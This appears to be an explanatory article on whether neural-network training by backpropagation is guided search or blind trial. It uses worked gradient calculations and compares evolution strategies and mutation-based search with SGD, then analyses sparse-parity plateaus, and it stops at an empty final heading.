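# Guided search or blind trial: how neural networks trained by backpropagation find complex patterns

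## What does it mean to call training a guided search or a blind one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into a score for each thing the photograph might show. What it computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Modern training relies on backpropagation, a method for working out how each weight should change to reduce the error.

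Backpropagation gives every weight a direction to move at every step, but the error often stays where it is for a long stretch and then drops abruptly. This has encouraged two rival descriptions of training. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) presents deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as an evolutionary process of trial and error. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, an explainer for general readers, describes training as "intelligently calculating the most helpful perturbation" of the weights. Both describe the same few lines of code, so it helps to see first what those lines do.

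### Layers, weights and loss

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The usual function, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In Cotra's small example, three inputs feed two neurons, which feed two outputs, using ten weights in total. The nonlinear function makes stacking layers worthwhile, because without it several layers collapse into a single linear one, as Boston University's *Neural Networks I* points out.

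The number of neurons in a layer is its width. *Neural Networks and Backpropagation* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with 3,072 inputs, a middle or "hidden" layer of width 100, and ten outputs, one for each class of image. It describes the hidden neurons as templates that the ten classes share. The more general word is feature, meaning a property of the input that some part of the network computes and later parts use. For example, a neuron that responds to wheel-like shapes could raise the scores for both "car" and "truck".

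Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. A common choice squares the difference between each output and the right answer, then averages over the examples. Every setting of the weights has some loss, so we can picture a landscape in which height is loss and each weight is a direction. The gradient is the list of slopes at the current point, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight a small multiple of its slope (the multiple is the learning rate) and repeats. Computing the exact gradient over a large dataset at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch, often of 32 to 256 examples. The random weights that training starts from are called the initialisation.

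### One step of backpropagation, with numbers

A crude way to find a slope is to nudge one weight and run the network again. In *Regularization and Optimization*, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) raise a weight of 0.34 by 0.0001, and the loss falls from 1.25347 to 1.25322, a slope of −2.5. This method requires an extra run of the network for every weight, at every step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes together with a small multiple of the computation needed for a single run, however many weights there are.

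Boston University works the method through on about the smallest network that shows everything. It has one input x, one hidden neuron with output h, and one final output ŷ:

z = w₁x + b₁  
h = ReLU(z)  
ŷ = w₂h + b₂  
L = ½(ŷ − y)²

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, y is the right answer and L is the loss. Suppose training starts with w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −2 and b₂ = 1, and the only training example is x = 1, y = 0. The forward pass gives z = 1.5, h = 1.5 and ŷ = −2, so the output is too low by 2 and the loss is 2.

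The backward run uses the chain rule of calculus: if a affects b and b affects c, then the effect of a on c is the product of the two effects. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, puts this as a rule for each point in the network: take the signal arriving from the output side and multiply it by the local slope. Starting from the loss:

1. The loss changes with ŷ at the rate ŷ − y, which is −2. Raising the output would lower the loss.
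2. The bias b₂ adds straight into ŷ, so its slope is also −2. The weight w₂ multiplies h, so its slope is −2 × 1.5 = −3.
3. The signal that reaches h comes through w₂, so it is −2 × −2 = 4.
4. Since z is positive, ReLU lets the 4 through unchanged. The bias b₁ therefore has slope 4, and w₁ has slope 4 × x = 4.

With a learning rate of 0.05, the step changes w₁ to 0.8, b₁ to 0.3, w₂ to −1.85 and b₂ to 1.1. Running the network forward again gives an output of −0.935 and a loss of 0.437. The step changed all four numbers at once, each in proportion to its own slope, without testing any alternatives.

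The same example shows that a gradient gives the slopes only at the current weights. If those slopes had stayed constant throughout the step, the loss would have fallen by 0.05 × (4² + 4² + 3² + 2²) = 2.25, which is more than the entire loss. It actually fell by 1.56, because the slopes change as the weights move.

The other limit is more serious. With the same weights but an input of x = −1, z is −0.5, ReLU outputs zero, and the slopes for w₁, b₁ and w₂ are all exactly zero, so only b₂ can change. If every training example put the hidden neuron in this state, then however large the error was, no signal about it would reach w₁ and b₁, which compute the feature, and they would never change again. Engineers call such a neuron a dead ReLU.

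### What information picks the next candidate

Any training procedure produces a series of candidates, each a complete setting of the weights. Procedures differ in the information they use to choose the next candidate. Blind trial means proposing candidates without information about which would be better, then keeping those that test well. Guided search means choosing each candidate using information about which changes reduce the error. Several other methods fall between or outside these two categories.

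Guess and check draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data, and a failed guess has no influence on the next. *How neural networks are trained*, a chapter of ml4a's online textbook, gives the example of a modest network that recognizes handwritten digits and has 11,935 weights and biases. Allowing only ten possible values for each gives 10^11935 combinations, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the universe. Fei-Fei and colleagues introduce random search to their students as a "very bad idea", and report that it reached 15.5% accuracy on an image task where the best methods reach about 99.7%.

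However, the number of combinations alone doesn't determine how long a blind search would take, because that depends on the share of combinations that work. If one in a thousand worked, a few thousand guesses would be enough, however many combinations there were. For real networks, that share has to be measured.

Mutation with selection adds a memory of the best candidate so far. It alters that candidate at random and keeps the change if the score improves. Each change is still blind, but it builds on earlier improvements. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, shows how much this helps with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 letter wheels that must spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. At one guess a second, spinning all the wheels afresh each time would take about 10^25 years. If each correct letter stays fixed but the letters must come right in a set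 order, the expected time is about ten minutes. If any letter can lock at any moment, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half.

Most of that gain comes from the lock's response to partly correct phrases. A phrase with twelve correct letters has to score better than one with eleven, or there is nothing to retain. If the lock responded only to the complete phrase, mutation with selection would do no better than guess and check. The same condition applies to anything that learns from scores, which is why so much of the argument about neural networks is about whether a half-learned pattern already reduces the error on a given task, and by how much.

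Applied to networks, mutation with selection means trying a number of small random changes to the weights and keeping the best. Cotra notes that with billions of weights, testing a reasonable sample of possible changes takes too much computation. *Optimizing Deep Neural Networks with Multiple Search Neuroevolution* (2019) similarly notes that neuroevolution methods, which evolve networks without derivatives, can need more steps than SGD and perform worse when the network is relatively large, since every weight adds a dimension to the search. The boundary between guided and blind search is blurry. Evolution strategies score many random changes and then move toward those that scored well, which is in effect a way of estimating the slope. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites several results in which step-by-step random search rivals reinforcement learning (training by reward) on control problems.

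Gradient following uses the slope of the loss for every weight at the current point. Plain SGD involves no trial in the ordinary sense, because it computes one change and makes it, without comparing it to others or undoing it if the loss rises. This fits poorly with an evolutionary description of training, which Nielson and Elton can maintain only because they define an evolutionary process very widely: variants arise "by any means", random or otherwise, and over time the better ones survive. Their definition includes route-finding algorithms, gradient descent and the growth of science. They see two nested loops in deep learning, an outer one in which engineers try different settings such as the learning rate, and an inner one in which the weights follow the slope. The outer loop does look like trial and error. But the definition is too wide to show whether the inner loop is guided or blind,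 since it would apply equally to a procedure that didn't use the slope. Arthur's recipe for cumulative selection is stricter and requires random variation. In SGD, the randomness lies in the initial weights and the choice of batches. Given those, the gradient and the learning rate determine the step.

This guidance is still only local. The slope gives the best direction for a very small move from the current weights. It doesn't show whether lower error lies beyond a region of higher error, or whether a feature that is useless now would become useful once another feature existed.

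Design with foresight does use such information. In *Search versus design*, an essay on how people solve engineering problems, Alex Flint describes a designer as someone who understands the materials and builds up from them. A person building a shed knows that timber will bear a load, can be cut at an angle and will not bend, and can therefore reject a bad plan before sawing anything. In Flint's account, design alternates between construction, which puts pieces together, and factorization, which rearranges the result into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. He calls search "construction without factorization" and classes gradient descent as search. In his description, evaluation computes the loss and its gradient, construction uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly, and the process works by trial and error.

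Flint and Cotra do not really contradict each other, because Flint compares SGD with an engineer and Cotra compares it with random tweaks. Flint also has a different worry, which is whether people can understand the product well enough to trust it. A programmer who writes a sorting routine can check it piece by piece, but someone who trains a network to sort can run any number of tests and still not know what it will do with a longer list. This difference would remain even if every training step used perfect information about the slope.

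### Three questions in one

So far the comparison has been about how a procedure gets from one candidate to the next. People who call training blind sometimes mean instead that much of the solution was already present by chance in the random initial weights, or that random sampling would have ended in the same place. These are separate claims, and training can be guided at each step while still depending heavily on luck in the initial weights.

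Suppose the small network above has only one training example, x = −1 with right answer 0. If the initialisation gives w₁ = 1, the hidden neuron is dead and never learns. If it gives w₁ = −1, with the other three numbers as before, then z is 1.5, the signal passes, and the first step takes the loss from 2 to 0.437, as in the worked example. Both runs follow the gradient exactly, but the sign of one random number determines whether the hidden neuron contributes. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a comparable mixture of guidance and chance in real training runs on a puzzle about hidden bits. No run got lucky early, as random search sometimes would, but the time to success depended strongly on the initial weights. The lottery ticket hypothesis goes further, proposing that a large network contains a small subnetwork whose lucky initial weights let it train well on its own.

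How training reaches a solution is also a separate question from whether random sampling would reach the same one. Arthur's two ways of opening the lock both end at the same 23 letters, one after ten minutes and the other after 10^25 years, so the shared result is no evidence that the faster method was guessing. According to the volume hypothesis, among all the weights that fit a network's training data, those that generalise, meaning that they also do well on new examples, fill far more of the space, so random guessing would find them too if it could run long enough. If that is right, the gradient mostly makes the search faster, and networks generalise because of the shape of the space. If it is wrong, following the gradient must be steering networks toward solutions that guessing would usually miss.

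Evidence on one of these questions often does little to answer the others. To study the route, researchers have to look at the weights during training. To study the role of starting luck, they repeat a run from different initialisations or transplant the lucky weights. To test a claim about the destination, they need networks that were actually found by guessing, which currently limits the test to cases where guessing is computationally feasible.

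## How much does a gradient tell that random tries do not?

Following the gradient and trying random changes can both improve a network, and both do better with more computation. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how much computation each method uses and how much information it gives about the weights.

### Every slope for the price of a few runs

Nudging one weight at a time is slightly inaccurate as well as slow. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that a very small nudge loses precision to rounding, while a larger one approximates the slope poorly. Backpropagation computes the slopes exactly and needs only as much computation as a few runs of the network, which mathematicians call the cheap gradient principle.

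Counting multiplications shows why this holds. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, which has a million weights. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication. The backward pass needs two more per weight. One multiplies the arriving signal by the weight's input to get the weight's slope, and the other multiplies the signal by the weight itself to pass the signal back to the previous layer. Together, the two passes need three times as many multiplications as the forward pass alone, whatever the size of the layer. Backpropagation saves work by using the same signal for many weights. In the small worked example, the signal of 4 that reached the hidden neuron gave the slopes of both w₁ and b₁, and it could also have been used for a thousand other weights feeding that neuron. Nudging, by contrast, repeats all the later calculations for each weight.

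*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) states that computing a full gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives four to five times as a common figure. Backpropagation also needs extra memory, because the backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass.

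### One number per trial

A random trial takes about one forward pass and returns one number, the new loss. In the worked example, the slopes were 4 for w₁, 4 for b₁, −3 for w₂ and −2 for b₂. If a trial lowers b₁ by 0.01 and raises the other three by 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.05. The change to w₁ raises the loss by 0.04 and the change to b₁ lowers it by the same amount, but the trial returns only the total.

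Evolution strategies get round this by multiplying each random direction by the change in loss it produced, then averaging the results. In the trial above, the direction was (+1, −1, +1, +1) and the loss changed at a rate of −5, so the estimated gradient is (−5, 5, −5, −5). The true gradient is (4, 4, −3, −2), so the estimate has the wrong sign for w₁ and is too large in magnitude for all four weights. But averaging the estimates from all sixteen possible combinations of signs gives exactly the true gradient, provided the weight changes are small enough for the slopes to stay constant.

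Nobody can try every combination in a large network, so what matters is how fast the average improves. Suppose there are P weights and N independent random directions, with the change to each weight drawn from a bell curve of variance 1 and then scaled down. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the estimate into a useful part and a useless part, which leads to the answer in four steps:

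1. Divide each random direction into a component u along the gradient and a remainder at right angles to it. A small sideways move leaves the loss unchanged, so the trial returns u times the gradient's length.
2. Multiply the direction by that number. The part along the gradient is now u² times the gradient's length, and since u² averages 1, this part averages out at the true gradient. It is the signal.
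3. The sideways part is equally likely to point either way, so it shrinks as trials accumulate, but slowly. It is spread over P − 1 dimensions, and averaging N trials leaves it about √((P − 1)/N) times as long as the signal. It is the noise.
4. The correlation between the estimate and the true gradient is the signal divided by the length of the whole estimate. By Pythagoras this is 1/√(1 + (P − 1)/N), which for a large network is very nearly

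correlation ≈ √(N / (N + P))

A correlation of 100% means the gradient estimated from random trials points in the same direction as the true gradient, and 0 means they are unrelated. With as many trials as weights, the correlation is 71%. With far fewer trials than weights, raising the correlation tenfold takes a hundred times as many trials. A correlation of 95% takes more than nine trials per weight. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) measured how many trials simulated networks of different sizes needed to reach 95%, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of weights, as the formula predicts.

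### Learning digits at a correlation of 3.9%

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI used random trials instead of backpropagation to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The networks often did about as well as those trained by the reinforcement learning methods of the time. This was surprising because the formula suggests that random trials have little chance of training large networks. Zhang, Clune and Stanley then measured how closely the method followed the gradient in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). They tested it on recognizing the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images, because they could also compute the true gradient for that task.

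The network had 3,274,634 weights, and each step used 10,000 random trials to estimate the gradient. The estimate's correlation with the true gradient averaged only 3.9%. Still, the network reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for SGD.

If all 10,000 trials had used independent directions, the formula would give 5.5%. The likely explanation is that the trials came in mirrored pairs, with each random direction followed by its exact opposite. For small changes, the second trial of a pair gives the same number with the sign reversed, so each pair tests only one direction. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they used pairs, but Salimans and colleagues, whose method they were testing, always did. A second measurement, in which the correlation reached 20% at about 274,000 trials, supports this explanation.

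| Trials | Measured correlation | Formula, all independent | Formula, mirrored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| 274,000 | 20% | 27.8% | 20.0% |

Pairs also remove a source of noise. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that using raw scores, without subtracting the score of the unchanged network, adds noise proportional to that score. Zhang and colleagues used raw scores, so without pairs the noise would have varied with the loss. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation that hardly changed during training.

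SGD is noisy too, because it uses batches. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients from two random batches of 50 images had an average correlation of 39.04%. If their errors were independent, each would have had a correlation of about 62% with the gradient for the whole dataset. So ordinary training also follows an imperfect estimate of the full gradient, though a far better one than 10,000 random trials provided.

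They then ran SGD with enough random noise added to each gradient to match the evolution strategy's correlation with the true gradient. The two learning curves were almost identical, even in the small fluctuations caused by the choice of batches. This is good evidence that the evolution strategy was learning by following a noisy gradient, rather than through some separate benefit of random search. Over 40,000 steps, noisy SGD reached 98.39% accuracy with a 4% correlation and 98.99% with a 20% correlation, while SGD without added noise reached 99.11%.

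However, each step of the evolution strategy took 10,000 forward passes over the batch, while backpropagation needs the equivalent of a few. Zhang and colleagues considered the extra computation "clearly unwarranted" for tasks like this one, where the exact gradient is available.

### Averaging over steps

A correlation of 3.9% is enough to learn from because training takes many steps. The errors at different steps are independent and largely cancel, while the useful movements add up as long as the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports an extreme case, from experiments first described in a 2023 thesis. The network had about 79,500 weights and used one random direction per step, for which the formula gives a correlation of about a third of 1%. After ten passes through the training images, it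 had reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for backpropagation. It eventually reached about 97%, after some 450,000 steps and the equivalent of 75,000 passes.

Even mutation with selection follows the gradient in this way. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a simple version that mutates every weight at once and keeps any change that does not raise the loss.

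Whitelam and colleagues start from the fact that a small mutation affects the loss only through its component along the gradient. Before selection, each mutation is as likely as its mirror image, so the average movement is zero. Selection then rejects the mutations that point uphill and keeps their downhill mirror images. The sideways movements of the survivors still average to zero, so the average movement is straight down the slope. If the mutation to each weight has standard deviation σ, this movement is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per attempt. It doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, so the process matches, on average, a form of gradient descent with steps of fixed length. They also analyze a version that sometimes accepts a mutation that raises the loss, with a lower probability for larger rises. On average, that version follows ordinary gradient descent, in which steeper slopes give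 longer steps.

The result holds only if the same weights always give the same loss and the mutations are small enough that the loss changes almost linearly across them. With larger mutations, a network may still learn, but by a different route, and with very large ones it will not learn in any practical time. The match is also with the average of many runs from the same starting weights, and individual runs vary around that average.

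To test the prediction, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine curve. They ran the mutation procedure 100 times and averaged each weight across the runs. Each averaged weight was essentially the same as the one gradient descent produced, although the values from individual runs were scattered on either side.

In a network of this size, the formulas imply that an average attempt moves the weights about 150 times as far sideways as downhill. But the total sideways movement is random and grows only with the square root of the number of attempts, while the total downhill movement grows in direct proportion. If the slope kept the same direction, the downhill movement would overtake the sideways movement after about 23,500 attempts. Selection therefore guides the search, though each attempt contributes very little. The proof covers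 only a single mutating network, so it doesn't show whether training resembles natural selection, which acts on whole populations.

### A million trials per step

Much more computation is available now than in 2017, and Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, found a way to use it more efficiently. The weights of a layer form a grid, or matrix, and an ordinary evolution strategy draws a random number for every entry in it. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, that is a million numbers per trial. Their method, EGGROLL, draws one random list of 1,000 numbers for the rows and another for the columns, and multiplies them together to fill the grid. This takes 2,000 random numbers. (Using several pairs of lists, and adding up the grids, gives a closer match to fully random changes.)

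The larger saving is in running the altered networks. All the trials share the same original weights, so a graphics processor can do the main multiplication for the whole group efficiently, then add a quick correction for each trial. Sarkar and colleagues report that this made training about a hundred times faster for networks with billions of weights. Although each change has a very simple structure, averaging thousands of them produces a more complex one, so the method can still move the weights in any direction. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that the update approaches the true gradient as networks grow, as long as the random changes shrink fast enough.

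The trick reduces the computing resources each trial needs, but it doesn't make the trial more informative. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) calculates that the number of trials needed for a given accuracy still grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 trials per step, its error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better). They also used backpropagation to train a Transformer, the standard design for language models, on equal batches of data. It had the same number of layers and the same layer width, and its error was 3.58. The EGGROLL model needed around 180 times as many GPU-hours. The result shows that random trials can train a language model from scratch if there are enough of them. With only two trials per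 step, the results were much worse. Because the two models had different designs, the better score doesn't show that random trials would beat backpropagation at training the same network.

Random changes can work where there is no gradient, because a random trial needs only a score. The model's weights were all 8-bit integers, which can only move in jumps, so ordinary backpropagation had no slopes to follow. Random changes can also find improvements that the slope misses. Salimans and colleagues describe an evolution strategy as climbing a blurred version of the landscape, in which each point takes the average score of its surroundings. In the earlier example of a dead neuron, with x = −1 and a right answer of 0, the slope for w₁ was zero. But lowering w₁ by 0.6 would make the neuron active again and cut the loss from 0.5 to 0.32. A random change of about that size could find this improvement,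 while the gradient at the starting weights does not reveal it.

### Evolving the features first

Another way to make random search practical is to search a smaller space. In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) argue that the space of weights is far too large to explore at random, so they search for good activations (the outputs of a network's inner layers) instead.

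They took an untrained image classifier and worked on each training image separately. At the first of four points in the network, they created 240 random variants of the activations and ran each through the remaining layers to see how well it led to the correct label. They kept the best 20, averaged random pairs of them, added noise and repeated this for 300 generations, then fixed the best variant and moved to the next point. The whole search took 510 generations per image. Afterwards they used gradient descent to train a network, with its inner layers trained only to reproduce the evolved activations.

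On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method reached 88.3% accuracy, against 89.1% for ordinary SGD. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has a hundred classes, it reached 61.6%, against 62.3%. The gap on CIFAR-100 widened to 2.6 points when both methods also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The inner layers of the two kinds of network had little in common, so the networks reached similar accuracy using different features.

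This method still used gradient descent to train the network. Random variation with selection supplied the target activations, using the correct label for each image, and could evolve separate activations for every one. Gradient descent found the single set of weights that had to work for all the images and for unseen ones. To help it, Vegesna and Dahal had to smooth the evolved patterns to make them learnable, and they tripled the number of layers in each part of the network.

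### When every trial fails

Dailey and colleagues found that an evolution strategy can improve a model even when none of the random changes it tries is an improvement. They took an already trained language model with about seven billion weights, an unusually favourable starting point for random search, and trained it to solve small Sudoku puzzles using 30 random variants per step. Early on, some variants scored better than the current model. Later, every variant scored worse, step after step, yet the model kept improving.

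This is because, with billions of weights, random changes all have almost exactly the same length, and near a good solution any change of that length does roughly the same amount of damage. The damage differs only slightly between variants that lean a little toward the gradient and those that lean away from it. The method compares the variants with one another, then moves toward those that did less badly and away from the rest, taking a much shorter step than the random changes. Making the random changes smaller worked less well, because small irregularities in the score then hid the differences between variants. Moving the same short distance toward only the best of the 30 variants improved the model, but less than using the weighted average of all of them.

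Ordinary mutation with selection would have rejected all 30 variants. The evolution strategy drew equally random variants but made progress because it used their scores to choose its next step. A search that uses random trials is therefore blind only if their results don't influence where it goes next.

The guidance was still far weaker than a gradient would give. Dailey and colleagues estimate that the weights moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one, though this harmed the model surprisingly little. By the correlation formula, an estimate that correlated even 50% with the true gradient would have taken more than two billion trials per step.

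## When a network suddenly solves a puzzle, did it stumble on the answer?

On a task like MNIST, most improvements lower the error, because a network that recognizes 0s and 1s makes fewer mistakes even if it still confuses 4s with 9s. On other tasks the error stays flat for thousands of steps and then drops suddenly, which looks much more like a lucky guess. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested whether networks use guessing to solve a puzzle where learning only part of the answer doesn't lower the error.

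### A puzzle with no partial credit

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe the puzzle as a light bulb and a row of n switches. Only k of the switches control the bulb, and flipping any one of those always turns it on or off. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, along with whether the bulb is on for each setting, and has to predict whether it will be on for new settings.

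Each switch has the value +1 if it is up and −1 if it is down. The state of the bulb, y, is the product of the values of the k relevant switches, where +1 means on and −1 means off. The bulb is therefore on only when an even number of the relevant switches are down. Computer scientists call this task sparse parity, "sparse" because k is usually much smaller than n.

Suppose switches A, B and C control the bulb, and a learner guesses A, B and D. Its prediction is right whenever C and D are in the same position, which happens half the time. A guess with no correct switches is also right half the time, so two correct switches out of three score no better than none. The same is true of the version of Arthur's lock that responds only to the complete phrase.

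The examples do contain the answer. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the relevant switches from roughly as many examples as there are switches. But a network trained by SGD averages slopes over examples instead of solving equations, and almost every average looks like noise.

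Barak and colleagues used standard training methods to train several kinds of network on the puzzle, including Transformers. Accuracy typically stayed near 50%, no better than a coin toss, for a long time and then rose abruptly.

### What blind trial predicts

If training were guess and check, every guess would have the same chance of success, and some runs would succeed almost at once. Out of a million such searches, about 67,000 would finish within a tenth of the median time. If the searches never tried the same set of switches twice, about 50,000 would. Barak and colleagues ran training a million times, and none of the runs succeeded early.

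They also looked at why some runs took longer than others. Runs with the same initial weights but different random examples finished at similar times, while runs with different initial weights varied more. If noise from the examples were moving the weights around until they happened to land on a solution, runs with the same initial weights should have finished at very different times. Luck therefore affects how long training takes, but mostly through the choice of initial weights.

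Width gives another test. If each neuron were making its own guesses, a network with a thousand times as many neurons would make a thousand times as many guesses per step, and should finish far sooner. Barak and colleagues tried widths of up to three million neurons and found diminishing returns, with no sign of such a speed-up. (That result is for plentiful fresh examples. Edelman and colleagues found that width does act as a parallel search when examples are limited and most initial weights are zero.)

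The networks also solved puzzles with small k much faster, though nothing in their random initial weights favours small sets. With 30 switches there are about a billion possible sets of relevant switches, of which only 4,060 have exactly three members. A searcher who picked sets of any size at random would need about a billion guesses on average, whether k was 2 or 10.

Of the four results, this last one is the weakest evidence against blind trial, because a search that tried all single switches, then all pairs, then all triples would also adapt to k. The timing results are harder to reproduce by guessing. They suggest that something accumulates during the flat stretch, at a rate that the initial weights largely determine. A case small enough to work out by hand shows what accumulates.

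### The slopes in a five-switch puzzle

Take five switches, x₁ to x₅, with x₁ and x₂ controlling the bulb, so that y = x₁x₂. The network is a single ReLU neuron whose five weights all start at 1, with no bias. It adds up the switches and passes on the total if it is positive, so it is active when at least three switches are up, which happens in 16 of the 32 possible settings.

The loss is −y × ŷ, which is lower the more closely the output ŷ follows the bulb. The slope for a weight is then the average of −y times that weight's switch over all 32 settings, with settings where the neuron is inactive counted as zero.

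For the relevant weight w₁, the quantity to average is y × x₁ = x₁x₂x₁. Since x₁ times itself is always 1, this is just x₂. For the irrelevant weight w₃, nothing cancels, and the quantity is x₁x₂x₃. Adding these up over the settings in which the neuron is active gives:

| Switches up | Number of settings | Sum of x₂ | Sum of x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
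| Total | 16 | 6 | −2 |

Dividing by 32 and reversing the sign gives a slope of −3/16 for w₁ and +1/16 for w₃. By symmetry, w₂ has the same slope as w₁, and w₄ and w₅ have the same slope as w₃. With a learning rate of 0.8, one step of gradient descent raises the two relevant weights to 1.15 and lowers the three irrelevant ones to 0.95. The network has begun to separate the relevant switches from the rest without testing any set of switches.

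The choice of loss makes little difference here. The squared error used in the earlier examples would add the same amount to all five slopes, because all five weights start out equal, so the slopes for relevant and irrelevant weights would still differ by 1/4.

The puzzle gives no partial credit to guesses that commit to a particular set of switches, but there is still a slope because this neuron doesn't commit to any set. Its output depends a little on all five switches and is already slightly correlated with the bulb (the average of y × ŷ is 3/16). The slopes show which weights to raise and which to lower to strengthen that correlation.

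A single neuron can't solve the puzzle, because the bulb is on when both relevant switches are up and also when both are down. But the bulb depends only on how many relevant switches are up, so once the irrelevant weights no longer affect the result, k + 1 ReLU neurons can compute it exactly, using a standard construction that Shoshani and Shamir give.

### The Fourier gap

The same cancellation happens in larger puzzles. Multiplying y by a relevant switch leaves a product of k − 1 switches, while multiplying it by an irrelevant one gives a product of k + 1. Each weight's slope therefore measures how strongly the neuron's on-off state correlates with one of these products. Mathematicians call such correlations Fourier coefficients, because any function of the switches is a sum of products of switches, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Gradient descent can distinguish relevant weights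 from irrelevant ones because of the Fourier gap, which is the difference between the coefficients for k − 1 and k + 1 switches.

For a neuron with all its weights at 1, the correlation with a product of m switches shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−m/2). The relevant slopes are therefore of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and the irrelevant ones are smaller by a factor of about n. When k is odd, the neuron also needs a bias, because without one these correlations are all zero. If the initial weights are a random mix of +1 and −1, only the signs of the slopes change.

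This signal is real but can be very faint. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the average, so averaging B examples leaves random error of about 0.7/√B. For the signal to match the noise, B has to be about half of one over the squared slope, which grows as n^(k−1). With 51 switches, the exact formulas give:

| Relevant switches | Size of relevant slopes | Size of irrelevant slopes | Examples for signal to equal noise |
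|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 380,000 |

Reliably telling 51 weights apart takes several times more examples than this. With ordinary batches of 32, the four-switch puzzle would need around 12,000 steps before the accumulated signal matched the accumulated noise, assuming the slopes hardly changed. The same averaging over steps let evolution strategies learn from an estimate with a 3.9% correlation. During those roughly 12,000 steps, the relevant weights would drift in a consistent direction while the accuracy stayed close to 50%.

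### Why the error stays flat and then collapses

Slow drift explains a long wait, but it doesn't alone explain the sudden drop at the end. To study the drop, Barak and colleagues analyzed a simplified network. The switches fall into k groups, with one relevant switch in each. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the k sums together.

In this network, the average slope for every irrelevant weight is zero. The slope for a relevant weight depends on the product of the other relevant weights, so a rise in one makes the others rise faster. If k is 3 and the three relevant weights all equal u, then u grows at the rate u². It takes 50 units of time for u to grow from 0.01 to 0.02, but only half a unit to grow from 1 to 2.

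Now suppose each group has 10,000 switches and every weight starts at 0.01. The irrelevant switches in a group add up to random noise of a typical size of about 1, so a relevant switch has little influence on the sign of its sum until its weight gets near 1. The sign of the network's output is its prediction, and its accuracy changes as follows:

| Time | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
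| 0 | 0.01 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 50.0% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 50.0% |
| 95 | 0.2 | 50.2% |
| 99 | 1 | 66% |
| 99.5 | 2 | 93% |
| 99.7 | 3.3 | 99.9% |

The relevant weights grow tenfold before the accuracy visibly changes. They grow smoothly throughout, and the error collapses both because each weight speeds up the others and because the network needs all three to predict the bulb. In the model, starting the weights at 0.005 instead of 0.01 would make the whole process take twice as long, which may explain why initial weights matter so much for timing.

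In a case like this, the size of the relevant weights is a progress measure, a quantity read from the weights that improves steadily while the error appears stuck. Someone who tracked it could tell at time 50 that the run was halfway to a solution, but guess and check has no such quantity to track.

However, a progress measure alone doesn't prove that a search is guided. Barak and colleagues note that a program listing every set of switches in order also has one, which is its position in the list. That position shows only which sets are wrong, whereas halfway through training, the network's relevant weights are already twice as large as the irrelevant ones, so comparing them would identify the answer.

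*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on a fixed collection of examples, with puzzles of 400 switches and k = 2, 100 switches and k = 3, and 50 switches and k = 4. Under ordinary SGD, the error on new examples plateaued for a long time before falling. A modified method shortened the plateau by rescaling the hidden layer's gradient so that its weaker directions move as fast as its stronger ones. That makes sense if the plateau is the time a weak signal takes to build up, and would be harder to explain if the network found the answer by accident. The plateau is not inevitable either, since Barak and colleagues describe a setting without one.

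### What the proofs assume

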